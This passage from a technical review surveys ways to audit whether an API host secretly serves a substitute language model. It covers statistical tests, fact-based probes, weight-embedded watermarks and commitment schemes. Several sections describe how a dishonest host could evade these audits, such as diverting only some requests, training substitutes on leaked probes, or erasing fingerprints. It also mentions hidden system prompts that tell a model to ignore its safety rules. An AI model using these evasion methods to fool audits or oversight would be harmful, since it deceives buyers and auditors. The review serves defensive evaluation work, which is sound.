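Neither test detects 8-bit weights well. The rank-based test did better than the two-sample test against all three 4-bit models, though only barely against Llama, and on programming prompts the two-sample test did slightly better against 4-bit Gemma. Both tests easily detected hidden system prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety rules, with average power of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank-based test and 0.75 to 0.82 for the two-sample test. The rank-based test also had the highest average power when the host used a different model.

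When the same model ran on a different type of GPU, the rank-based test flagged it in 6–9% of trials and the two-sample test in 8–14%, both somewhat above the intended 5%. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested a host that knows the method, but they suggest it could predict which prompts would produce unusual scores from the substitute and send those to the real model.

### Sellers who substitute only some requests

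A seller can make detection harder by serving the target model most of the time. The substitute's answers are then a small part of the sample and may shift an average no more than an honest host's choice of temperature does. *API-TAIL* looks for individual answers that the target model would have been very unlikely to write.

Like the rank-based test, it sends each prompt once and scores the answer on a local copy of the target. It uses the *surprisal* of each token, which is minus the logarithm of the token's probability. Some surprise is normal, because the model samples its tokens and some prompts leave it many options. The score therefore compares the surprisal $s_t$ at each position $t$ with the average $H_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ that the model's own probabilities imply at temperature $T$:

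$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens and the model offers three options at each position, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average surprisal is 0.80 per token, so the total surprisal of the model's own answers averages about 24, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. An answer with a total of 36 is 3.1 standard deviations above that average. The method counts every answer that is more than 3 standard deviations above it.

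The auditor doesn't know the host's temperature, however. If it is higher than the auditor assumes, unlikely tokens appear throughout the sample and an honest host looks suspicious. *API-TAIL* rescores the whole sample at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80, and keeps the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero. This removes a shift that affects all the answers, but a few answers from another model barely change the chosen temperature, so they still stand out. In one set of simulated audits, diverting 10% of requests moved the chosen temperature only from about 0.50 to 0.57.

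Besides setting a temperature, some honest hosts penalise repeated words, exclude unlikely tokens or add a default system prompt. The auditor therefore runs the local copy under 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings and simulates 2,000 honest audits for each. For each combination, the auditor finds the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold for the real test. An honest host using any of those combinations should then fail no more than about 5% of the time, even though the auditor doesn't know which one it uses.

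For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200. A host that diverts 10% of its requests will return about 20 answers from the substitute, so roughly 8 of those have to stand out. If it diverts 5%, about 8 of only 10 answers have to stand out, which makes the test much weaker.

The table shows how often the method flagged a 10% diversion using 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and the auditor set the temperature. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and used the host's default settings, as a typical customer's request would.

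| Target model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
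| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Detection was low only for the previous release of the same model. Doubling the sample to 400 requests raised detection of the outside provider's version to 62% on short answers and 93% on long ones. It did not change detection on long answers from the developer's platform, which the test flagged in at most 7% of audits even when a quarter of requests went to the substitute. It is unclear why two copies of the same old model gave such different results.

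The method raised few false alarms on real hosts. The researchers tested 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the two target models honestly, and none failed more than 6.9% of simulated audits. But they simulated the dishonest hosts by mixing real answers from substitutes with answers from a local copy of the target, choosing at random which requests to divert. They did not test a seller that diverts only simple requests, on which the two models write much alike, or one that trains the substitute to write more like the target.

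*API-TAIL* reports that the two-sample and rank-based tests had no power against a 10% diversion once it set their thresholds to allow for the same range of honest settings. This is plausible, because both tests respond to any shift in the whole sample, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging every honest shift will also miss a small diversion. But the result comes from the developers of a rival method, who adapted both tests. In the main comparison, the two-sample test used only two answers per prompt. With ten, it still had no power against the two substitutes tried, even at a 25% diversion.

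### Is testing with ordinary prompts too expensive?

A buyer who spends a lot on a model can afford all three tests, although two of them need a computer that can run the model.

| | Two-sample test | Rank-based test | API-TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to the host | 250 | 100 | 200 |
| Different prompts | 25 | 100 | 200 |
| Text from the host is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor needs the target's weights | No | Yes | Yes |
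| Reference answers per audit | 250 | 10,000 | None after calibration |

Gao and colleagues say each commercial audit costs under $1. *API-TAIL* reports at most $0.16 in host charges, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Its calibration takes much more computing, but the auditor can reuse the results until the target model or the range of allowed settings changes.

A buyer may not need to send extra requests. The two tests that use one answer per prompt require only the text of the prompt and its reply, so a buyer could in principle run them on ordinary requests that the host has already answered. The host would then have no separate probes to recognise. This would work best with *API-TAIL*, which doesn't require knowing the temperature, but nobody has yet reported such an audit.

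The right number of requests depends on how much diversion the buyer wants to detect. Zhang, Zhang and Qin criticise most existing audits for fixing the number in advance, which leaves the auditor unable to tell whether a given diversion is detectable at a reasonable cost. Their method estimates how much information each answer from an endpoint provides and uses that estimate to set the number of requests.

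### Where does a trusted reference come from?

The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* score the host's text with the target model's own probabilities, so the auditor needs the weights. A buyer therefore can't use either test to check a reseller of GPT, Claude or Gemini, although the developer of a closed model could. The two-sample test needs only text, and the auditor can collect reference answers through the developer's official API.

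If the developer is itself under suspicion, Gao and colleagues suggest using the same endpoint's earlier answers as the reference. This can reveal a change, but a host that served a substitute from the first day would pass. A change may also have an innocent cause, such as an update the developer announced.

A cooperative host can offer stronger evidence. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes these statistical tests from checks that use a shared random seed, the starting number that determines how software draws its tokens. With the same seed, a verifier can compare individual tokens instead of whole distributions. A buyer can't demand this from a reseller who returns only text.

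### Honest hosts that fail

A test that is sensitive to small changes in text will also detect changes unrelated to fraud. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the two-sample test rejected Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial. The service left out the space at the start of each answer. Because the Hamming kernel compares texts position by position, the missing space shifted every other character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%, close to the rank-based test's 19%.

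System prompts are harder to deal with. A test that can detect a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules may also react to a harmless instruction to be brief. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts, earlier text tests rejected genuine models more than half the time. *API-TAIL* includes a default system prompt among its allowed settings, but in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, it still flagged an endpoint that is documented as adding its own.

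An auditor can avoid such errors by widening the range of allowed settings. When *API-TAIL* left repetition penalties out of that range, the Qwen developer's own endpoint failed 27% of audits with short answers. Adding them cut that to 3.5%. But each new setting can raise the threshold, which makes real substitution harder to detect.

The allowed range also determines what counts as substitution. *API-TAIL* allows some 4-bit weights, and endpoints that advertised 4-bit precision nearly always passed on short answers. On long answers, six Gemma endpoints failed between 2% and 53% of audits. Each used 4-bit weights, ignored the requested temperature, or did both. A buyer who paid for full precision would want 4-bit endpoints to fail every time, and so should leave 4-bit weights out of the range.

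## Can a question be published and still be hard to fake?

Nobody has yet shown that a question stays hard to fake once a host has trained on it. An auditor can still publish the method if its security doesn't depend on keeping the questions secret. Faking the answers might cost about as much as running the target model, so a dishonest host would gain nothing. Or the method might rely on a different secret, such as a key, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. A good way to check any such claim is to assume that the host has trained a substitute model on everything the auditor has published.

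### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* uses questions about obscure numbers, which have to be neither too easy nor too hard. Almost any model can give the boiling point of water, so the answer doesn't identify any of them. If a fact is too obscure, the target model gives a different answer each time. The useful questions are about facts between these extremes, for which the target repeats one answer, right or wrong, that many other models don't give. For example, GPT-5.4 gives the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane as 126 °C.

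In a comparison of four models, each model repeated its own recorded answers to these in-between questions 84–93% of the time, while the other three matched those answers 44–79% of the time. On well-known facts, the other models matched the recorded answers 78–96% of the time. On the most obscure facts, each model repeated its own answers only 39–45% of the time.

To find suitable facts, the auditor asks the target model to propose names and values in 15 subject areas, such as boiling points, drug half-lives and chromosome counts. A script turns each proposal into a fill-in-the-blank question. If a small, cheap model gives the same answer as the target, the auditor normally drops the question. The auditor then asks the target again under different settings and keeps the question only if the answers agree within a set tolerance, such as 3 °C for boiling points.

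Both screens improve detection. With 200 questions per audit, the full method detected DeepSeek-V3.2 posing as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 95 of 100 random selections of questions. Without the cheap model's screen, it detected the substitution in only 38. Without the screen for repeated answers, detection of Claude Sonnet 4.6 posing as GPT-5.4 fell from 99 selections to 49.

The decision rule counts mismatches with the recorded answers. Suppose that when the auditor asks again, the target contradicts 3 of its 224 recorded answers (1.3%), about the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The target's true error rate could be higher, so the method uses a 99% upper confidence limit, here about 4.4%. As in the ten-probe example, the auditor then calculates the probability that a model with that error rate would give at least as many mismatches as the host did. The host fails if this probability is below 5%, which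 with 224 valid answers means 16 or more mismatches. A substitute that disagreed with the target on 20% of the questions would give about 45. The calculation treats the answers as independent, although up to ten questions share one request.

*KBF* tried every pairing of 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was in the target's price tier or a cheaper one, including all 12 within a family. It wrongly rejected none of the 16 genuine endpoints, and none of 28 in September 2026, when the researchers generated new questions for a pool that included GPT-6 Astra. Even if those 44 trials were independent, the true false rejection rate could be as high as 6.6%. System prompts and temperature changes, which disrupt many text comparisons, caused no errors in another 30 trials with genuine models and 60 with substitutes.

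The method is weaker against a seller who diverts only some requests. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the test caught 95% of cases only once the seller diverted 15–34% of requests to budget substitutes, or 22–55% to substitutes of the target's own class.

It also missed 13 of the 85 pairings in which the substitute was more expensive than the target. A more capable model can often reproduce facts that a weaker one can only just reproduce. A seller has little reason to substitute a more expensive model. The asymmetry is the best evidence that the answers are hard to fake, since a cheap substitute can't produce the facts unless the host supplies them.

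### Can a host learn the facts?

A substitute model could probably fake the answers to a published set of questions. It could memorise a few hundred numbers, or the host could store them in a table. *KBF* counts a hidden fact database as a form of substitution, but the auditor sees only the answers, not where they came from.

New questions are cheap, however. In May 2026, the researchers generated 3,696 of them for six flagship models for $7.07, about a fifth of a cent each. A model that learns one compound's boiling point also learns little about another's, so training on old questions should help it less with new ones than learning a writing style does.

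Suppose a substitute disagrees with the target on 40% of the questions it hasn't learned and on 1.3% of those it has. In the 224-question audit, the substitute would need to learn about 86% of the questions to have an even chance of passing. A host whose substitute had learned only an old set would therefore fail unless the new set overlapped heavily with the old one.

Independently generated question sets could overlap heavily. The host can run the released scripts too, and the scripts stop searching a subject area once the target stops producing new stable facts. If the target has only a limited stock of such facts, a patient host could collect most of them. *KBF* doesn't measure this overlap or test a substitute trained on earlier questions. Its 155 detections all involved unprepared substitutes.

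The original questions are also easy to recognise, because each request contains up to ten blanks from one subject area. The researchers tried four other formats, including single questions in ordinary wording. Each format caught all ten substitutions and raised no false alarms in five trials with genuine models. But few customers ask for the boiling points of obscure compounds, so a host could send all such questions to the target at little cost. The method gives no guarantee against a host that recognises every question, and its developers advise auditors to keep the questions private and change them between audits. They have published how to write the questions, but the protection depends on the host not knowing the next set.

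The questions can also go out of date without a leak. All 16 models still matched their recorded answers after seven weeks, and 10 of 11 did after about six months. The exception was GLM-5, whose mismatch rate rose from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor who didn't recheck the official model might have blamed an honest reseller for that change.

*KBF* flagged 7 of 28 real reseller endpoints across six platforms. Six of the seven were advertised as Claude models, although two of the seven results were close to the threshold. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five of them and the more expensive version on one. One would expect this if sellers cut costs on expensive models, but it doesn't show which models they used instead.

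### One-word answers

Bruckner's trivial questions need even less preparation. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often.

To compare two models, the auditor calculates the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between their answer frequencies, $p$ and $q$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}.$$

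Here $H$ is the entropy in bits, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. If one model answers heads 70% of the time and the other 40%, the divergence is about 0.07. The auditor averages the divergence over all combinations of task and language, and accepts the host if the average is low enough.

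With all 40 combinations, the test can be set so that the false acceptance and false rejection rates are both 7.3%. With eight combinations, each rate is 10.6%, and with one it is 23.3%. Even at 7.3%, about 7 of every 100 honest endpoints would fail. The genuine trials also compared two halves of one collection of answers, which is easier than comparing a reseller with the official API. When the two sets came from different providers of the same model, the median divergence rose from 0.140 to 0.227, compared with 0.463 for different models.

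Asking new questions costs little, since the audit suggested earlier takes only 240 one-word replies, or a few cents at most. The auditor also needs reference answers to each new question from a trusted copy of the model.

Bruckner considers hosts that forward known questions to the genuine model and hosts that try to reproduce the target's answers to any question of this type. Bruckner argues that the second kind would have to copy so much of the target's behaviour that they might as well run the target.

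No experiment tests this argument, and it is too strong for the questions that Bruckner published. The median share of a model's most common answer was 71%, so a few numbers describe most of the distributions, and the released data includes all of those numbers. A host could reproduce those frequencies without copying anything else about the target. The experiment on tool choice described earlier supports this. The argument is more plausible for questions that the host can't anticipate, but then it depends on the auditor choosing new questions.

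The method also can't cover every current model. It measures answers that a model gives immediately, so Bruckner excluded models that always reason before replying. Some flagship chat endpoints used 40–60 tokens for a one-word answer without showing any reasoning, and Bruckner excluded those as well.

### Random sequences of two words

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for a long random sequence using only two words, such as "car" and "sun". It converts the words to zeros and ones and calculates 57 statistics, 31 of them from a standard set of tests for random-number generators. A classifier then identifies the model from these statistics.

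At most positions in the sequences, the model gives one of the two words a much higher probability than the other. The two probabilities were generally within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of positions. Each sequence therefore depends mostly on the model's weights and settings rather than on the random draw.

The method is meant for regulators who have tested a model in one configuration and want to know whether a company still runs it that way. It is therefore designed to detect changes that LLMmap is designed to ignore, such as a new system prompt or temperature. Richardeau and colleagues tested 25 open models in 237 configurations. From 32 answers, the method identified the exact configuration 77% of the time, compared with at most 33% for a retrained LLMmap. It rarely confused one underlying model with another, and most of its errors were between versions of the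 same model with different system prompts or numerical precision.

The method did much worse on configurations missing from the database, recognising only 41% of them as new, and only 23% of its warnings were correct. A buyer can't assume that a seller's substitute is in the database. The method's sensitivity to system prompts could also make an honest seller look dishonest.

The auditor can make a new question by choosing another pair of words. The 77% is an average over 31 pairs, so the method doesn't depend on one lucky choice. But the classifier needs new training data for each pair. At 300 answers per configuration, the full database would take about 71,000 answers. A buyer interested in one target and a few likely substitutes would need far fewer.

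Richardeau and colleagues assume that the host is honest. They compare the fingerprint to a license plate, which is useful even though criminals can forge one. They also consider a host that sends requests for random sequences to a random-number generator, and point out that the results would be suspiciously random. A substitute model trained on the target's sequences would not have that flaw. The host can learn from the published code which statistics to match, but it is unknown whether training on one pair of words would carry over to another.

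### A signature in the probabilities

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) examines how hard it is to forge a signature based on the geometry of a model's output. The log-probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, and the model's weights determine its shape. An auditor can check whether a host's log-probabilities lie on the target model's ellipse. To pass, a forger has to work out that ellipse and produce outputs that fit it.

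Forging the signature is harder than copying a few answers, but the work required is only *polynomial*, meaning it grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Cryptographers want it to grow much faster. Changing the outputs or the weights also erases the signature. That would help someone hiding a copied model, but not a dishonest seller, who needs the signature.

Few buyers could use the test, because it requires log-probabilities. When the paper appeared, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that offered them, and only for a few models and through workarounds. An auditor can't run the test on a reseller that returns only text.

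### A secret key in place of secret questions

An implanted fingerprint can use public questions if a secret key is needed to read the answers. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) train a model to put a hidden statistical signal, or *watermark*, into its answers on one subject. In their main experiments, the "subject" is the French language, so any prompt in French produces the signal.

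At each step, the key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into 25% "green" tokens and 75% "red" ones. The watermark multiplies the odds of a green token by $e^{\delta}$, which is about 55 for the main experiments' $\delta = 4$. This raises a combined green probability of 25% to about 95%. The division changes with the preceding token, so the watermark doesn't favour a fixed list of words that would reveal it.

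Watermarking software usually makes this change while the model is writing, so anyone who runs a copied model could leave the software out. Gloaguen and colleagues put the watermark into the model's weights instead. They freeze one copy of the model as a teacher and train a second copy to match the teacher's watermarked probabilities on French text and its original probabilities on other text.

To check a suspect model, the developer asks 1,000 questions in French and uses the key to count the green tokens. If $G$ of $L$ tokens are green and the expected share is $\gamma = 0.25$, the score is

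$$z = \frac{G - \gamma L}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)L}}.$$

An unrelated model usually scores between −2 and 2. If 26% of the suspect's tokens are green, a single 200-token answer scores about 0.3, which is within that range, but 1,000 such answers together score about 10. The real test also discards repeated sequences of tokens so that one stock phrase isn't counted many times.

Gloaguen and colleagues could still detect the signal after every change they tried on three models, including lowering the precision of the weights, training the model further and having a second model reword the answers. The developer needs only text from the suspect model, and the 1,000 answers cost roughly $0.20.

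### Does the watermark stay within its subject?

Gloaguen and colleagues report that the signal is detectable only on the chosen subject, and that the model's output on other subjects is almost unchanged. The question seems to matter more than the language of the answer. When a system prompt required replies only in English, the model mostly replied in English, but its answers to French questions still carried a weaker signal.

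A host that trains on everything published would know the method and could have the French questions, but it couldn't identify the green tokens without the key. Further training on ordinary French conversations weakened the signal in each answer, but 1,000 answers were still enough to detect it. Unlike a secret question-and-answer pair, the key also stays secret after a test, because the host sees only French prompts.

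The subject is a second secret. A host that knew it could refuse all French prompts, but would lose its French-speaking customers. Informed hosts have also had partial success against such watermarks by other means, which the next section covers. The developer may have to reveal the key to prove ownership to a sceptical outsider, and can't change the key in copies already in circulation.

The watermark is better evidence that a model was copied from the target than that it is the target. The second copy learned the signal from the teacher's probabilities, so a cheap substitute trained on the target's French answers might learn it too. A developer would want to detect that kind of copying, but a buyer who took the signal as proof that a model was the full one could accept the substitute.

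### The damage to French writing

The original watermark lowers the quality of the answers that carry it. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and asked for stories in French. The text's *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, rose from 4.63 to 28.27. The average score given by a judge model fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10.

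Gloaguen and colleagues had reported little harm, partly because they relied on benchmark accuracy. In the repeated experiment, accuracy on French benchmarks fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Hwang and colleagues also found that a figure labelled perplexity in the original evaluation was the average uncertainty of the model's own predictions.

Damage on this scale could reveal the secret subject. A host that compared the model's writing in several languages might notice that only its French was poor.

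Hwang and colleagues reduce the damage by favouring a green token only if its score is close to that of the model's first choice. Suppose the first choice is a red token with a probability of 40%, and two green tokens have probabilities of 35% and 0.1%. The original watermark favours both green tokens, even though the 0.1% token would look out of place, while the restricted version can favour only the 35% token. The restricted watermark is too weak to detect in a short answer, but the developer can combine the evidence from many answers. In one of the better settings, perplexity rose by only about 2%. The restricted watermark gave a better balance between quality and detection on all four models tested, even after changes such as lower precision and further training.

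### The order of the training data

A developer can also look for traces of the order in which a model saw its training text. Developers often shuffle this text, and a model tends to remember passages from late in training slightly better than early ones. A copied model inherits this pattern, while an unrelated model is not expected to share it. One test for copied models therefore compares the order of the training passages with the probabilities the suspect model gives them. The test is meant to work without any secrets.

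The comparison can use a *rank correlation*. The developer numbers $n$ passages in the order in which the original model saw them, then ranks them from least to most probable according to the suspect. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two positions of passage $i$, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The correlation is 1 if the two orders agree completely and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Some passages are easier to predict than others, but a random shuffle is unlikely to put most of the easy ones near the end. Even a weak correlation can therefore be strong evidence. With 100,000 passages, a correlation of 0.02 or more would arise by chance less than once in a billion tests.

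The developer must have kept a record of the order of the passages, and needs the suspect's probabilities for passages of its choosing. If an API returns only text, the developer has to estimate these probabilities from many sampled answers. Anyone checking the claim also needs the passages and their order. The method is therefore much better suited to testing open models with public training data than to a buyer's test of a closed model.

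The calculation rules out coincidence, but not deliberate imitation. A seller with the published passages could train a substitute model on them in the same order, which might produce the same correlation. Someone hiding a copied model could train it again on the passages in a different order to weaken the correlation. How hard either would be depends on how many passages the test uses and how much training it takes to shift the correlation.

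### Committing before the check

A seller who cooperates can provide a different kind of evidence. In an audit, the seller runs the model on a set of prompts and records its internal traces, the intermediate numbers that the model computes before it produces an answer. The seller then sends the auditor a *commitment*, a short code computed from that record. The seller can't later find a different record that gives the same code, so the code commits the seller to the record without revealing it. The auditor chooses which traces to inspect only after receiving the commitment.

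The order prevents the seller from preparing only the traces that the auditor will see. If 10% of the traces are false and the auditor picks 44 at random, the chance of finding at least one false trace is $1 - 0.9^{44}$, or about 99%. The auditor has to know what genuine traces look like, which for a closed model requires the developer's help.

A design from April 2026 uses this approach with a public library of probes. The design lets the seller know every question in advance, because a substitute has to reproduce the target's internal computation as well as its text. The seller could still try to retrain a whole model to fit the library, but the design's threat model excludes that case. It is still unknown how much this retraining would cost and how well the resulting model would perform on other tasks.

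A commitment also covers only the work it records. If it leaves out customers' requests, a seller can run the target model for the audit and a substitute for customers. Other methods, such as cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware, can show that a particular model produced an answer. As *KBF* points out, they protect buyers only if the provider installs them, and a reseller that profits from substitution has little reason to do so.

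## How should a fingerprint be tested before anyone relies on it?

Developers usually test fingerprints against changes made for ordinary reasons, such as further training on unrelated data, compression or a new system prompt. A fingerprint that survives these changes can still fail completely against a dishonest host who is trying to beat the test. A tester therefore has to prepare a substitute model as such a host would, and state how much the host is assumed to know.

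### Ordinary changes

LeaFBench, the benchmark Shao and colleagues built for their survey, compares fingerprints under 13 kinds of change. It starts with seven families of open models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters and adds fine-tuned, quantized, merged and distilled versions, as well as versions running with different system prompts, sampling settings or retrieved documents. For each of 13 original models, a fingerprinting method has to identify which of 149 models derive from it.

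The table shows how often each method scored a derived model above an unrelated one, where guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the share of derived models each method caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of unrelated models.

| Method | What it examines | Derived model scored higher | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Weights | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Weights | 99.4% | 94.3% |
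| REEF | Internal activity while the model reads text | 89.6% | 63.4% |
| Gradient | How errors would change the weights | 79.8% | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Answers to machine-optimised prompts | 71.2% | 22.7% |
| Two-sample test | Answers to ordinary prompts | 65.4% | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Answers to its eight queries | 63.2% | 25.3% |
| SEF | Average meaning of the answers | 58.1% | 28.2% |

The methods that examine weights were nearly perfect, but the four that need only text identified between 23% and 36% of derived models. If a developer used one of those four to check 1,000 models, of which 10 derived from its own, it would find two to four of the derived models and wrongly flag about ten unrelated ones.

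Further training weakened the fingerprints most. The four text methods scored the derived model higher only 51–62% of the time when it had been fine-tuned, compared with 57–76% when the weights stayed the same and only the prompts, sampling or retrieved documents changed.

The same four methods look much better on accuracy, at 82–89%, but a method that always answered "unrelated" would be right about 86% of the time if each family contributes a similar number of models, because no more than about one pair in seven would be a true match. Shao and colleagues warn against relying on one headline figure. For example, TRAP beats the two-sample test in the third column of the table and loses to it in the fourth.

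LeaFBench scores fingerprints on how well they serve a developer looking for copies of a model, so it counts a fine-tuned Llama as a match for Llama. A buyer who paid for the original would want the test to reject the fine-tuned version. The two-sample test is designed to detect such differences, so its low score on LeaFBench is not a fault for that buyer.

Papers that introduce new fingerprints often report similar tests. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that its implanted fingerprints mostly survived quantization and further training on general instructions and medical conversations. *KinGuard* (2026) also deleted 5% or 10% of the characters in each probe and merged the protected model with another. These tests are worth running because some fingerprints fail them. In the *KinGuard* experiments, ordinary further training completely erased an earlier scheme, Chain&Hash.

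LeaFBench includes two deliberate manipulations: a small model that rewrites incoming prompts, and random noise added to the tested model's output probabilities. The text methods did about as well against these as against a new system prompt. But neither manipulation exploits a weakness of any particular method. Shao and colleagues call evasion underexplored.

### A host that wants the fingerprint to fail

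In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues tested ten schemes against a host that has copied a developer's model and wants to hide the copying. The host knows how the scheme produces fingerprints, but not the random choices used for this model. It can change the model's weights or answers, but has no equally good model to use instead. It also has to keep the model useful, which the researchers measured with four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, specialist knowledge and factual recall.

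Every fingerprint failed in eight of the ten schemes, and 94% failed in a ninth, EditMF. The most resistant scheme was a keyed watermark by Gloaguen and colleagues, here hidden in answers about health care, which had a failure rate of 65%. The model kept at least 90% of its benchmark performance in most of the experiments. Good results under ordinary changes had not predicted these failures. For example, most Perinucleus pairs survive ordinary fine-tuning, but none survived the informed host.

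The failure rates depend partly on how the developer checks the answers. The summary reports a 100% failure rate for a scheme called FPEdit, but the detailed results show about 90% if the developer accepts the secret answer anywhere in the reply. In that case, the host loses about 10% of the model's performance.

A test can also work even when many of its individual probes fail. The watermark's 65% failure rate means that 35 of 100 health-care questions still gave a result that an unrelated model would give less than 1% of the time, so a developer who combined the answers could still identify the copy. A tester should therefore report how often the final verdict is wrong, as well as how often single probes fail.

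Nasery and colleagues trace the failures to four weaknesses and make four recommendations, which correspond closely:

| Weakness | Schemes affected | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match checking: the developer looks for a memorised answer word for word | 7 | Don't base the check on exact memorisation and repetition |
| Overconfidence: the model gives the secret answer an unusually high probability | 5 | Make sure the answers don't stand out in the model's probabilities |
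| Unnatural probes: the prompts look unlike anything a user would write | 4 | Make probes indistinguishable from users' own prompts |
| Spreading signals: traces of the fingerprint appear in answers to other prompts | 3 | Keep fingerprints independent of one another, and make sure a host can't discover them by prompting the model |

The study measured how often a developer would fail to recognise its own model, not how often a substitute would pass as the target. Even together, the four recommendations would not protect a buyer from targeted training, because a substitute can also learn to answer natural-looking questions that have no memorised answer. The experiments also did not cover reasoning models, models that use tools, or the rank-based test described earlier, which Nasery and colleagues say does not share the four weaknesses.

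### How much should the tester assume the host knows?

The safest approach is to repeat the evaluation, each time assuming that the host knows more. The table below sets out five levels of knowledge, combining assumptions that different studies make separately. No published study covers all five.

| The host knows | The tester trains a substitute on | What the result helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
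| Nothing | Data unrelated to the test | Whether the fingerprint is stable enough to use at all |
| The method | Prompts written from a general description of the method | Whether the auditor can publish the method |
| The probe distribution | New prompts of exactly the kind the auditor uses | Whether fresh probes of that kind are safe |
| The probes | Some of the actual probes, with the target's answers | Whether a partly leaked set is still useful |
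| The probes and the decision rule | The same probes, using the verdict to guide the training | Whether the auditor can publish everything |

LeaFBench, *Prompt2Fingerprint* and *KinGuard* mainly test against a host that is unaware of the fingerprinting. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of conditions. Its method, LLMPrint, uses 300 prompts to look for copied models. Each prompt asks for a random word and ends in a string of machine-optimised tokens that makes the original model slightly prefer one word of a pair, such as "lion" over "tiger". A suspect that shares enough of these preferences counts as a copy, and the researchers set the threshold using 13 unrelated models.

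Another test used copies of Llama 3 8B that LLMPrint had detected, after further training to remove the word preferences it relies on. LLMPrint still detected 96.7% of the copies when the host knew only the general method. Detection fell to 16.7% when the host also knew the settings and the fixed opening of the prompts but not the word pairs, and to zero when the host knew the prompts and the pairs.

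Hu and colleagues conclude that LLMPrint is strongly robust, but the middle result suggests otherwise. The test lost most of its power before the host had seen any real probes, so new probes of the same kind would probably not restore it. The first result alone would not have shown this loss.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a better outcome for a fingerprint that compares models' internal computations. The host knew the complete procedure and trained on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a public benchmark. The copy soon looked nothing like the original on those questions, but the real fingerprint still identified it. The outcome may have been better because the host's practice questions were less like the real probes than those in the LLMPrint experiment. Testers should therefore report where the practice prompts came from, as well as what the host knew about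 the method.

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* tests a host that knows half the probes, and it reports results for the two halves separately. With enough training, the model stopped giving any of the leaked fingerprint answers, but the training did not reliably suppress the answers to the other probes, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

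Those three studies concern a copier hiding a model. The spoofing study by Zhang, Li and Wang concerns dishonest sellers, and assumes a host that knows the probe distribution and the decision rule but not the exact probes. A tester can combine the levels in this way if a real host would know the same things.

The most demanding published test is in Liu (2026), *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*. It uses the design described earlier, in which the seller commits to a record of the model's internal computation. The 96 probes and the threshold are public, and Liu trained some of the substitute models directly on the probes. The test rejected all 17 attempts to pass. But the models had at most 9 billion parameters, and this method can't test a reseller who returns only text.

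### What should the tester measure?

The tester should report false acceptance rates separately for the probes used to train the substitute and for fresh ones. If the rate rises only on the training probes, the auditor can replace them. If it also rises on fresh probes, the auditor needs a different kind of question. The report should also include acceptance rates for the untrained substitute and the genuine target for comparison, since a test that accepts the untrained substitute 40% of the time was weak before the attack.

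Small samples can make a test look safer than it is. If a trained substitute fails 30 out of 30 independent trials, its true chance of passing could still be almost 10%. If it fails 100 out of 100, that chance could still be about 3%.

The substitute's general ability matters because the host has to keep its customers. *SELF* (2025), which tests a fingerprint based on weights, reports both the damage to the model and the change in its fingerprint. Its researchers trained Llama2-7B to escape its own fingerprint, and separately to resemble the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. Both attempts damaged the model badly and moved the fingerprint only a little.

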